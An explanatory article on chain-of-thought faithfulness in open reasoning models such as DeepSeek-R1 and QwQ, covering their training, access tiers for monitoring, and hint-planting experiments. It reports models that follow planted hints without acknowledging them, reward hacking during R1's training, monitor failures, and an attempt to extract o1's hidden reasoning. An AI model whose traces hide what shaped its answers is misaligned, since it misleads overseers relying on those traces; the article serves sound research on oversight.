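# Open reasoning models in studies of chain-of-thought faithfulness

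## What a reasoning trace is and who can read it

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. It can answer a question immediately or write intermediate steps first. Around 2022, researchers found that simply telling a model to go step by step led it to write such steps and improved its answers to hard problems. These written steps are called a chain of thought.

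Developers train a reasoning model to write a chain of thought before its answer by default. They usually do this by reinforcement learning, in which attempts that end in a correct answer earn a reward and become more likely. The text before the final answer is the model's reasoning trace. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reports that ordinary models tend to follow one approach to its end, while reasoning models try several, check their results and backtrack when an approach fails. Reasoning models also wrote longer responses in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025). On 100 varied tasks, five reasoning models averaged 27.6 sentences per response, compared with 14.4 for five ordinary models.

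Suppose the question is which planet has the shortest day, with the options (A) Earth, (B) Jupiter, (C) Saturn and (D) Mars. An invented trace, much shorter than most real ones, might run:

> Earth takes 24 hours and Mars slightly more, so it has to be one of the gas giants. Saturn is about 10.7 hours. Jupiter is 9.9, I think. Wait, did I swap those two? No, Jupiter is the fast one. So B.

The final answer, "B", follows the trace. DeepSeek-R1, the open model at the center of this subject, writes its trace between a pair of think tags.

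The invented trace may not be a record of how the model got to B, though it reads like one. The model computes its final answer from the question and the trace together. The answer can depend on the written steps, but the model can also compute it from the question and what it learned in training, without using those steps at all.

### Faithfulness and what people confuse it with

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects the computation and the factors that produced the answer. Researchers tend to focus on either the computation or the factors. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, define a step as faithful if the model's activations (the numbers the network computes between input and output) encode the step's content and that encoding helps cause the output. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, focuses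 on the factors and asks whether a model accurately states what influenced its answer. This second version is much easier to test, and the faithfulness percentages people quote usually come from it. In both versions, faithfulness is a relation between a text and a computation, so nobody can establish it by reading the text alone.

A plausible trace is one that convinces a reader. Suppose the planet question now includes a sentence in which a professor favors Saturn, and the model answers C, writing in its trace that Saturn is a gas giant and turns in under eleven hours, much faster than Earth or Mars. These facts are true and sound like a reason for the answer. But if the model answers B whenever the sentence about the professor is absent, the professor's opinion determined the answer, and the trace is plausible but unfaithful. A faithful trace can also look terrible. Qwen's *QwQ-32B-Preview*,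 the model card for an early reasoning model, warns that the model might switch languages unexpectedly or go round in circles, but its answer can still depend on text like that.

Whether a trace is correct is separate from whether it is faithful. A model that met the planet question many times in training might produce B from memory and write down three accurate rotation periods that it didn't use to reach the answer. A model with a wrong figure for Saturn, such as nine hours, might use that figure and answer C, and its trace would then be false but faithful. Young's study relies on this independence. Its questions come partly from MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice exam questions in which about 6.7% of the official answers are wrong. Those errors distort accuracy scores but not the faithfulness score, which depends only on whether a model that followed a planted suggestion mentions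 its influence.

A trace is complete to the extent that it contains everything that contributed to the answer. No trace is fully complete, since each token results from billions of arithmetic operations, which a few paragraphs cannot list. A faithful trace may therefore omit how the figure of 9.9 hours came up, but it must include what decided the answer. When researchers plant a suggestion and check whether the trace mentions it, they are testing for one important omission. But even a trace that includes every factor can be unfaithful if it misstates their roles. For example, a trace could include the professor's opinion and all four rotation periods but dismiss the opinion as irrelevant, when the model in fact chose C because of it. In a small set of cases where Li and colleagues had planted an expert's endorsement of a wrong answer, 73% of the traces mentioned the expert. They declined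 to call those traces faithful, because a mention does not show how the endorsement affected the model.

Monitorability is the degree to which a reader or another model can detect a given behavior from what is shown. Li and colleagues make it measurable by requiring a specified monitor to detect the behavior more accurately than a simple baseline, on cases not used to set up the monitor. The same trace can therefore be monitorable for one reader but not for another.

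They found that either it or faithfulness could occur without the other. In the experiment with the endorsed wrong answers, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 served as monitor and was given the question, trace, final answer and correct answer. It correctly classified all 22 cases, 11 in which the endorsement had changed the answer and 11 in which it had not. A rule that used only the final answer did just as well, so the behavior was easy to detect, but detecting it does not show whether the traces were faithful.

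The other experiment used code-security questions. A jury of three OpenAI models saw the code, the trace, the model's answer and a reference answer, and graded each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. On 59 held-out analyses by a 14-billion-parameter model, the jury matched the human grade 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have matched it 53% of the time. In one case the jury unanimously accepted an argument that null characters inside a string would cause a buffer overflow because one C function would undercount the string's length. The functions that measure, copy and join the string all stop at the same null character, so there is no overflow. The jury failed to recognize that the analysis was wrong, but the trace may well have reflected what the model computed. Li and colleagues expect newer models to make better monitors, which seems right, but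 a better monitor would raise monitorability without changing faithfulness.

### Four tiers of access

The properties someone can test depend on what they can see. Li and colleagues distinguish four tiers of access, ordered by distance from the model's computation, and point out that each step further away can lose information or add distortion.

Tier I is the model's internal computation. Studying it requires a copy of the model's parameters, or weights, so outside researchers can do this only with open-weight models. With the weights, they can read or change the activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that predicts information from the activations, such as which answer the model is heading for. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run into another and see whether the answer changes. Venhoff and colleagues used another technique, called steering. They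 averaged the activations at places where a model abandons an approach, then subtracted the overall average. Adding this difference to the activations while the model was writing made it backtrack more often, and subtracting it made the model backtrack less often. Only tests at this tier can directly check whether what a trace describes corresponds to something in the computation.

Tier II is the complete raw trace. With it, researchers can plant a hint (material in the prompt that points to one answer), collect the cases in which the model's answer switches to the hinted one, and count how many of the traces acknowledge the hint. They can also search traces for contradictions and for steps that do not support the conclusion. Other tests require writing into the trace as well as reading it. Researchers cut it short, insert an error, or let the model continue many times from the same point,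 and see how this affects the answer. Anyone who runs their own copy of a model can do this, but a customer who receives the trace over the internet often cannot. Young, for instance, accessed all twelve models in *Lie to Me* through a commercial service, so that study uses Tier II evidence even where the weights would have allowed more.

Young traces the methods of both kinds of experiment to two 2023 studies of language models without reasoning training. Turpin and colleagues put biasing features, such as suggested answers, into prompts and found that models followed them without mentioning them. Lanham and colleagues truncated and corrupted the chains of thought of Claude models to see how much the answers depended on them.

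Tier III is a processed trace, typically a summary that the provider releases in place of the original. Summarizing can remove hedges, backtracking and self-correction, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Researchers can still plant a hint and search the summary for it, but if they find no mention, they cannot tell from the summary alone whether the model never wrote about the hint or the summary omitted it. They can also test monitorability by measuring how often a monitor that reads only summaries catches a given behavior.

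At Tier IV, researchers can read only the explanation that a user sees next to the answer. They can vary the question, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation states the reason. This tests the explanation but cannot show whether a hidden trace was faithful, because the explanation is written separately and under different pressures (clarity, company policy, persuasiveness). Closed providers mostly offer the third and fourth tiers. Li and colleagues ran experiments only at the first two, on open-weight models, so their warnings about what summaries lose are reasoned expectations, not measurements.

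### The open models

OpenAI's o1 was the first model to show how much this kind of training could achieve, but OpenAI kept both its traces and its training recipe private. The first open counterpart was QwQ-32B-Preview, from Alibaba's Qwen team. In *QwQ*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) noted its release on 27 November 2024 and its open license, and thought it clearly inspired by o1. DeepSeek (2025), a Chinese company, released DeepSeek-R1 and six smaller distilled models on 20 January 2025. Marjanović and colleagues call R1 the first highly capable reasoning model with accessible traces. That claim depends on the words "highly capable", since QwQ-32B-Preview was two months older, but R1 did score much higher. On AIME 2024, a competition mathematics exam, DeepSeek reported 79.8% for R1, 79.2% for o1 and 44% for the QwQ preview.

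The last two releases in the group that most early studies draw on are the finished QwQ and an updated R1, called R1-0528. Willison (2025), in *QwQ-32B*, dates the finished QwQ to 5 March 2025, and DeepSeek (2025) published R1-0528 on 28 May. The weights of R1-0528 are also public, and NVIDIA's model card, *DeepSeek-R1-0528*, refers users to the MIT license.

| Model | Released | Parameters | License |
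|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 27 November 2024 | 32.5 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 671 billion, 37 billion active | MIT |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 20 January 2025 | 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion | MIT; the Qwen2.5 originals are under Apache 2.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 20 January 2025 | 8 and 70 billion | MIT; the originals are under the Llama 3.1 and 3.3 licenses |
| QwQ-32B | 5 March 2025 | 32.5 billion | Apache 2.0 |

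"Active" parameters are the ones that R1 uses for a given token, and they vary from token to token. All 671 billion parameters still have to fit in memory, and DeepSeek's instructions in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) for running the model assume 16 data-center GPUs. Alibaba advertised QwQ-32B as fit for consumer-grade hardware. The distilled models are Qwen and Llama networks that DeepSeek fine-tuned on text from R1. They are small enough for a modest laboratory to study their internals, so Venhoff and colleagues ran their steering experiments on three of them, and Li and colleagues used the 14-billion-parameter one as their main model. Such findings are about Qwen or Llama networks that imitate R1's writing and may not hold for R1 itself.

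DeepSeek observed that R1 sometimes skips its reasoning and produces an empty pair of think tags, and it advises users to force every output to begin with the opening tag. Qwen gives the same advice in the model card for *QwQ-32B*. A researcher who ignores this advice will collect some blank traces, which contain no acknowledgments.

"Open" here means that the weights are public. Marjanović and colleagues note that DeepSeek did not release R1's training data, so outsiders cannot check whether R1 had seen a given test question before. For OLMo 3 Think, the American research institute AI2 also released the training data and intermediate versions. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, a September 2026 study, includes OLMo 3 Think partly because of this openness. The study also uses Alibaba's Qwen3, which lets users switch the reasoning off, to compare answers from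 the same weights with and without a trace.

The second generation of test subjects includes Qwen3, OLMo 3 Think, OpenAI's gpt-oss (about 20 and 120 billion parameters) and DeepSeek-V3.2, whose Speciale variant came out in December 2025. Young's March 2026 study of twelve models mixes the generations and still includes R1 and QwQ-32B. Its table of models lists the parameter count of ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash as undisclosed, which is hard to reconcile with open weights, since anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters.

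By August 2026, at least one large comparison no longer included R1 or QwQ. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) covers 15 models, with gpt-oss and OLMo 3 Think appearing again alongside Qwen 3.5, Google's Gemma 4, DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2, Kimi K2.6 and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling. The smallest has 4 billion parameters. The largest, DeepSeek V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters (49 billion active) and an MIT license, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. Five of the 15 have 284 billion or more. Few university groups have the hardware to inspect activations at that scale, so open weights will often mean Tier II access in practice for these models.

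Developers keep releasing newer open models. In October 2026, *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) highlighted DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, which has 552 billion parameters; Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro; and Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from the American company Reflection. In November, Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open model by parameter count according to *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily Online, 2026). Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 the same week, according to *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* (PYMNTS).

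## How DeepSeek-R1, its distillations and QwQ were trained

DeepSeek first described R1's training in *DeepSeek-R1*, and then in a *Nature* article with a long supplement, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The details matter for faithfulness because a model rewarded for how its trace reads may learn to write traces that read well regardless of how it reached its answers. Two of R1's rewards depended on what the trace contained, and R1 also learned from thousands of edited examples. Popular accounts suggest that R1 was free of this pressure. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, for example, describes a process that rewarded correct answers and did not teach the model to follow reasoning examples selected by people, which is roughly true of R1-Zero, an experimental model that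 DeepSeek trained before R1.

### R1-Zero and group relative policy optimization

DeepSeek began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained only to continue text, and gave it problems whose answers a program could check, such as math problems with a single numerical result or coding problems with test cases. DeepSeek prompted the model to reason between think tags and then answer. The model earned an accuracy reward for a correct answer and an equally weighted format reward for using the tags, but DeepSeek did not score the text between the tags.

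DeepSeek used fixed rules to score responses on reasoning tasks. Developers often use a reward model, a neural network that scores responses, but DeepSeek had seen its models exploit flaws in reward models during long training runs (reward hacking). It had also tried scoring individual reasoning steps. According to the *Nature* supplement, it gave up because steps are hard to define, their correctness is hard to judge, and a model that scores them is also vulnerable to reward hacking.

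The training algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same question several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group. DeepSeek used 16 attempts per question, but four are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the question is again which planet has the shortest day, and the accuracy and format rewards are worth one point each:

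| Attempt | Trace | Answer | Accuracy | Format | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compares the four rotation periods | B (Jupiter) | 1 | 1 | 2 | +0.90 |
| 2 | Picks Jupiter because it is the largest | B (Jupiter) | 1 | 1 | 2 | +0.90 |
| 3 | Swaps the figures for Jupiter and Saturn | C (Saturn) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.30 |
| 4 | Guesses, without using the tags | D (Mars) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.51 |

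The last column is the attempt's reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here the mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation about 0.83. If all four attempts had earned the same reward, the model would have learned nothing from it. GRPO compares each attempt with the group's average reward, whereas PPO, an older algorithm, needs a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward from a partly written response. That prediction is especially hard for long traces, since the model may later contradict what it wrote early on.

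The algorithm then adjusts the weights to maximize this quantity, averaged over many questions:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left[\min\left(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\right) - \beta D_i\right]$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the probability of attempt $i$ under the adjusted model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Maximizing the expression makes attempts 1 and 2 more likely and attempts 3 and 4 less likely. The clip limits how much the expression can increase when one good attempt becomes more probable, and $\beta D_i$ is a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the current model every 400 steps.

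Attempts 1 and 2 get the same push, although the second reached the right answer for a bad reason. Because $\rho_i$ measures the probability of the whole attempt, the push applies to the trace as well as the answer. An answer-only reward therefore changes the trace without grading it, by making whatever text came before correct answers more likely. Over thousands of questions, picking the largest planet will often fail and comparing the relevant figures will usually work, so useful reasoning should become more common. But this process has little effect on sentences that don't change whether the answer is correct, and a truthful remark about what influenced the answer could easily be one of them.

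Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. DeepSeek presents this as behavior that emerged without instruction, though it also says that V3-Base's training data already contained a lot of reasoning text, including web pages with answers from OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning may have amplified a style the model had already learned.

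### The four rounds that produced R1

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To fix this, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained R1 in four rounds, alternating between supervised fine-tuning (in which a model learns to reproduce example texts) and reinforcement learning.

The first round used a few thousand "cold-start" examples. DeepSeek had R1-Zero solve problems and kept solutions that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of the traces in a natural, conversational style, a language model used those as a guide for rewriting others, and people checked the results. R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". Guo and colleagues say in the supplement that the motive was mainly to improve the product, since users find first-person reasoning more engaging, and they warn that the style may elicit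 "unwarranted trust". So when an R1 trace expresses confusion or a wish to double-check something, the phrasing partly reflects DeepSeek's choice of a style that users like. A human-sounding trace is therefore weak evidence that the model works in a human-like way, though the style doesn't make the content false. After this round the model scored 59.0% on AIME 2024, well below R1-Zero. Guo and colleagues attribute the lower score to the small number of examples.

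The second round used reinforcement learning with GRPO and rule-based rewards, as for R1-Zero, plus a language-consistency reward equal to the proportion of words in the trace that were in the target language. DeepSeek tested this reward separately on its distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The reward kept the language of the traces consistent, whereas traces increasingly mixed languages during training without it. Mathematics scores were about the same with the reward, but coding scores fell slightly, which DeepSeek accepted to make traces more readable.

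For the third round, DeepSeek assembled about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning problems with responses from the second round's model. DeepSeek kept only correct responses and discarded traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. The other 200,000 examples covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions. For some of these, DeepSeek prompted DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model, to write a chain of thought before answering, in short paragraphs and a conversational tone, starting from what the user really needs. The supplement calls these chains of thought "artificial reasoning traces". The filtering and the style instructions both shaped the traces that R1 learned to write, although neither was a reward.

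DeepSeek restarted from V3-Base and trained it on these examples, instead of continuing with the second-round model. Whatever that model had learned by trial and error therefore passed to R1 through imitation of its text. In the final round, DeepSeek trained the resulting model with 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning.

In that round, DeepSeek kept the rule-based rewards for reasoning problems and, in the last 400 steps, added two reward models for general requests. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary that the user sees, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The harmlessness model scored the entire response, including the trace.

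| Reward | What it scored | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Final answer | Yes | Both reinforcement learning rounds |
| Format | Tags around the trace | Yes | Both reinforcement learning rounds |
| Language consistency | Words in the trace | No | Both reinforcement learning rounds |
| Helpfulness | Final summary | No | Last 400 steps |
| Harmlessness | Trace and final summary | No | Last 400 steps |

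DeepSeek therefore rewarded R1 for more than its answers. The claim that it rewarded only answers probably comes from a statement in the paper's introduction that the reward depended solely on correctness. That statement is about R1-Zero, and it omits the format reward that R1-Zero also received.

DeepSeek trained the harmlessness reward model on responses to 106,000 prompts, each labeled "safe" or "unsafe". These labels have little to do with whether a trace mentions following a professor's opinion on an exam question, so the effect on hint experiments is probably small. The reward matters more for studies of R1 that test whether traces reveal harmful plans, since a trace that discussed one could have received a lower reward even when the final answer was harmless. DeepSeek kept this stage short because longer training on the preference rewards led to reward hacking. In one run with the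 helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on competitive programming fell.

Outside researchers can't easily measure the effect of the harmlessness reward. DeepSeek compared the model after each round, but only on benchmarks of ability and user preference. It lists the weights of R1-Zero and R1 as public, but not those of any version in between, and comparing R1-Zero with R1 would mix the effects of all four rounds.

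### Distillation as imitation

DeepSeek fine-tuned the six distilled models for two or three passes over the same 800,000 examples, without any reinforcement learning on R1's tasks. It says reinforcement learning could have improved them substantially, but it wanted to show what distillation could do alone.

The reasoning examples came from the model as it stood after the second round, before any harmlessness scoring, although DeepSeek describes the examples as outputs of R1. The distilled models therefore copied traces shaped by the language-consistency reward and the readability filter but not by the harmlessness reward, which makes them slightly cleaner test subjects than R1 in this respect.

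The reasoning style that a distilled model copies from its teacher may not play the same causal role as the original. Fine-tuning on an example raises the probability of each token given the text before it. This teaches a small model to write "wait, let me check that" where its teacher would have, whether or not the check affects its answer. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a check that never corrects an error gets no extra reward.

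A distilled model's reasoning trace may still help it produce the answer. The training examples also contain final answers, and the easiest way to predict the answer at the end of a long solution is to use the solution. Benchmark results suggest that the traces do help: the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 55.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's much more general GPT-4o. But we can't determine from such a score which sentences in the traces contributed.

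DeepSeek trained two models from Qwen2.5-32B, one by distillation and the other, Qwen2.5-32B-Zero, by more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The distilled model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0% for Qwen2.5-32B-Zero. Testing both for faithfulness would help separate the effects of distillation from those of reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek does not list the weights of Qwen2.5-32B-Zero as public.

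### What is known about QwQ

Much less is public about QwQ. In its March 2025 announcement of QwQ-32B, Qwen described two stages of reinforcement learning that started from a "cold-start checkpoint". The first covered mathematics and code. A verifier checked final answers to the mathematics problems, and a server ran the code against test cases. The second stage briefly trained general abilities such as following instructions, with rewards from a general reward model and some rule-based checks.

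The announcement doesn't specify whether the general reward model was given the trace or only the final response, which is the detail that matters most for faithfulness. It also omits the makeup of the cold-start checkpoint, the algorithm Qwen used and the number of steps in each stage. The Qwen model card adds only that post-training included supervised fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning, and NVIDIA's card, *qwen / qwq-32b*, lists the training data as unknown. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that QwQ-32B was trained with answer-only rewards. The announcement's description also covers only the finished model, while some early studies tested QwQ-32B-Preview.

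### Reward models and acknowledgment

In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that R1, QwQ-32B-Preview and a Gemini reasoning model acknowledged most kinds of hint more often than ordinary models did. They suspected that rewards were part of the reason. Developers usually train ordinary models with a reward model that scores the whole response, including any chain of thought. Because it scores a single response, the reward model can't detect that the answer would have been different without the hint, so it may treat a truthful admission as a fabrication. It may also have been trained on the preferences of users who like a tidy argument better than visible doubt. A program that checks only the final answer gives the same reward whether or not the response acknowledges the hint, so a habit of acknowledging hints can survive.

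Chua and Evans also suggest how answer-only rewards might encourage the habit. Models often struggle to reason with information they have not written down, so writing about a professor's opinion could help a model weigh it against other evidence and answer correctly.

To test the first part of this hypothesis, they took questions on which a hint had changed a reasoning model's answer and sampled ten more responses to each. They then paired responses that gave the same answer, one admitting the hint's influence and the other hiding it. They had no access to the reward models that companies use, so they prompted GPT-4o to rate each response separately from 0 to 10, with higher ratings for following the user's instructions. Excluding ties, the response that hid the influence got the higher rating in 63% (Gemini) to 71% (QwQ) of pairs.

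Some of the prompts told the model not to let the hint bias it, so GPT-4o could have been penalizing disobedience. But the preference was also strong for two kinds of hint that came without such an instruction. Chua and Evans also considered a penalty on length, which developers sometimes use to keep responses short. The shorter response in a pair was the one that hid the hint in 69% of cases for Gemini, 73% for R1 and 82% for QwQ, so choosing it would favor hiding the hint too.

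Another possible explanation for GPT-4o's ratings is that it was reacting more to inconsistent arguments than to admissions of influence. Hints in this study usually led models from a correct answer to a wrong one. In the paper's example, the response that admits the influence first identifies the right answer and then defers to the professor. It scored 0, while a response that simply asserted the wrong answer scored 9. The reason might not matter much for training, though, because a reward model with these preferences would discourage admissions either way.

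The evidence is indirect mainly because the experiment involved no training. One chat model, given a one-line instruction, tended to score admissions lower, but the reward models used in practice may not do the same, and optimizing against them may not make models stop acknowledging hints. The responses also came from reasoning models, whose traces are longer and more hesitant than the responses an ordinary model's reward model would score.

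R1 is an imperfect example of training that rewards only the answer. Chua and Evans note in a footnote that its harmlessness training also used a reward model to score the reasoning trace, though they consider this a smaller part of its training. R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model but differ in their rewards, their training examples and the length of their reasoning, so a difference in how often they acknowledge hints could have several causes. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same problems, use a reward model to score the trace for only one of them, and then give both the same hints.

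## Tests that plant a hint in the question

Most published faithfulness percentages for open reasoning models come from experiments that plant a hint in the question. To run one, researchers need the complete reasoning trace and a question with a short list of possible answers, but they don't need the model's weights.

### The procedure

The planet question can illustrate the four steps:

1. Baseline run. The model answers the question without a hint and picks B (Jupiter).
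2. Hinted run. The model answers the same question again, now with a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C (Saturn).
3. Selection. The researchers keep the case only if the answer changed to the hinted option. If the model stays with B or moves to D, they drop it.
4. Judgment. A judge model reads the trace from the hinted run and decides whether it acknowledges that the hint played a part.

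The result is the acknowledgment rate:

$$\text{acknowledgment rate} = \frac{\text{switched answers whose trace acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all switched answers}}$$

Researchers select cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, because a model that ignored the hint has no influence to acknowledge. If the model would have picked that answer anyway, researchers can't tell from the answers alone whether the hint mattered. Even a switch doesn't prove that the hint caused it, because a model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, and a trivial change of wording can change its answer when the choice is close.

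Suppose 20 answers switch to the hinted option when a hint is added, and 12 of the 20 traces acknowledge the hint, a rate of 60%. If 3 of the other 8 switches were random, the hint didn't cause them and they shouldn't count, so the rate is 12 of 17, or 71%. Researchers can't tell which switches were random, but they can estimate how many were by making an irrelevant change to the prompt and counting how often the answer changes.

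Chua and Evans did this by putting "Please answer this question:" in front of each question. They say random switching happens around 1% to 5% of the time, and they measured rates from 1.1% to 4.2% for individual models. Their hints typically changed 10% to 30% of a reasoning model's answers, so the correction is often small, though it is larger for models that switch a lot at random. QwQ-32B-Preview changed 4.0% of its answers after the neutral phrase and 15.4% after a hint about a professor, and it acknowledged the professor in 47% of the switches that followed the hint. Assuming the random changes never acknowledged the professor, the corrected rate would be about 51% if they were spread evenly over the three other options and 63% if they all landed on the hinted option.

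Random switching can be much more common on hard questions. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reports running Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 graduate-level science questions without any hint. The model got 52 questions wrong the first time and answered 16 of those correctly the second time. If hints had pointed to the right answers, each of those 16 would have looked like a switch caused by the hint. METR used a setting that makes the output more random. Chua and Evans used the least random setting, questions that the models mostly got right, and hints that usually pointed to wrong answers, which a model is less likely to reach by luck.

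### Reasoning models and ordinary models

Chua and Evans tested seven kinds of hint on MMLU questions. The table gives the acknowledgment rates, in percent, for three reasoning models and for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same base model as R1.

| Hint | What the model sees | QwQ-32B-Preview | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | A Stanford professor's choice of answer | 47 | 59 | 68 | 7 |
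| Black squares | Solved examples with a black square beside each correct option, then a square beside one option in the real question | 17 | 25 | 35 | 1 |
| White squares | The same, with white squares | 14 | 22 | 32 | 2 |
| Argument | A long argument for one option | 16 | 34 | 47 | 0 |
| Wrong example | The same question earlier in the prompt, with a wrong answer | 14 | 25 | 49 | 0 |
| Post-hoc | An answer that the model appears to have given already | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
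| "Are you sure?" | A user who doubts the model's first answer | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the seven ordinary models in the study scored above 13% on any hint. The gap between them and the reasoning models is far too large to be noise, at least for the first five hints. The order of the reasoning models is less certain. On the professor hint, the 95% margins of error are about 6 points for R1, 7 for QwQ and 10 for Gemini. R1's range overlaps both of the others, but Gemini's is entirely above QwQ's.

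The judge, GPT-4o, had to copy out supporting passages before deciding, and it passed a trace only if the trace attributed the answer to the hint, not if it merely repeated the hint. In one trace that passed, QwQ worked through a question about how new species form, repeatedly preferred option D, and then decided to "go with the professor's choice", which was A.

A model could do well on this test by crediting the professor whenever a professor appears. Chua and Evans checked for this by also computing precision, the share of responses crediting the hint in which the answer had switched. On the professor hint, precision was 63% for R1 and 68% for QwQ but only 24% for Gemini. So in about three quarters of the cases where Gemini credited the professor, it had given the same answer without the hint. This habit partly explains Gemini's acknowledgment rate of 68%, the highest in the table. On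 the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and the acknowledgment rate, Gemini drops from first place to last among the reasoning models, with 36 against 61 for R1 and 55 for QwQ. All three still score higher than the best ordinary model, which scored 22.

Length is another possible explanation for the reasoning models' higher acknowledgment rates. They often wrote two to five times as much as the ordinary models, which left more room to mention everything in the prompt. But an acknowledgment takes only one sentence, and DeepSeek-V3's median response to the professor hint was long enough to include one, at about 1,600 characters. Telling ordinary models to include all relevant factors didn't significantly raise their rates either. Length may still explain some of the difference, since the reasoning models' traces are long because of their habit of weighing several options in writing.

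The rates near the bottom of the table are harder to explain. Chua and Evans speculate that training makes some influences more acceptable to mention than others, and that deferring to an expert sounds better than giving in to a doubtful user. The post-hoc prompt also told models not to anchor on the earlier answer, so an accurate trace would have shown the model disobeying that instruction. R1's "Are you sure?" result could partly reflect its short traces, which had a median length of 675 characters, compared with more than 2,200 for every other hint. Length doesn't explain QwQ's 2% on the same hint, because its traces were nearly four times as long as R1's. The question does affect answers, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary model, changed its answer 43% of the time when the user doubted it and never acknowledged the reason.

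DeepSeek's distilled models seem to have learned part of R1's habit of acknowledging hints by imitating it. The 70-billion-parameter Llama distillation acknowledged the professor's opinion in 48% of switched answers, while the original Llama chat model stayed below 10%. The distilled model acknowledged the black squares in only 9%, compared with 25% for R1, and smaller distilled models tended to do worse. This fits with their training on R1's text. A model can learn from that text to write about a professor's opinion, but it may not reproduce the less common cases in which R1 mentioned a pattern of squares.

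An earlier version of the study, *Inference-Time-Compute* (Chua and Evans, 2025), reported results for QwQ and Gemini five days before DeepSeek released R1. Between the two versions, Gemini's rate rose from 3% to 47% on the argument hint and from 30% to 49% on the wrong-example hint. QwQ's rates hardly changed, apart from a drop from 52% to 47% on the professor hint. Google may have replaced the model behind the same experimental name, which can't happen with downloaded weights. Chua and Evans may also have rerun Gemini while keeping most of their QwQ results.

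They also wanted to test OpenAI's o1, but had no access to its reasoning traces. They tried and failed to get the model to reveal its reasoning or summarize the hints it had used. They couldn't tell whether o1 had never mentioned the hints in its reasoning or whether OpenAI's restrictions had stopped it from repeating what it wrote.

### Hints that leave the answer unchanged

Tests that examine only switched answers leave out every case in which a hint affected the reasoning but not the answer. *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Cornish and Rogers, 2025) covers all outputs. Cornish and Rogers tested R1 on 445 short logic puzzles, such as working out the order of five birds on a branch from a few clues. Of these, 281 came from BIG-Bench Hard, a public collection of difficult tasks, and they wrote the other 164 in the same style.

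Every hint pointed to option A, so the hints were helpful on the 146 puzzles where A was correct and harmful on the other 299. In the weak hint, a user said the answer might be A and asked for the model's opinion. The strong hint was a statement, labeled as a developer's note, that the correct answer was A. The subtle hint was a set of solved examples in which the answer was always A. Cornish and Rogers found no trace that mentioned this pattern.

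| Hint | Puzzles | Traces that mention the hint | Traces that recheck the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, A correct | 146 | – | 62.3% |
| None, A wrong | 299 | – | 62.9% |
| Weak, helpful | 146 | 4% | 54.8% |
| Weak, harmful | 299 | 29.8% | 71.9% |
| Strong, helpful | 146 | 1.4% | 45.2% |
| Strong, harmful | 299 | 94.6% | 99.7% |

The 94.6% figure is a share of all outputs with a strong harmful hint, so it isn't comparable with Chua and Evans's acknowledgment rates. In about 250 of those 283 traces, R1 mentioned the note and still gave the right answer. The strong hint switched only 31 answers, and R1 acknowledged it in 30 of those 31 traces, an acknowledgment rate of 97%.

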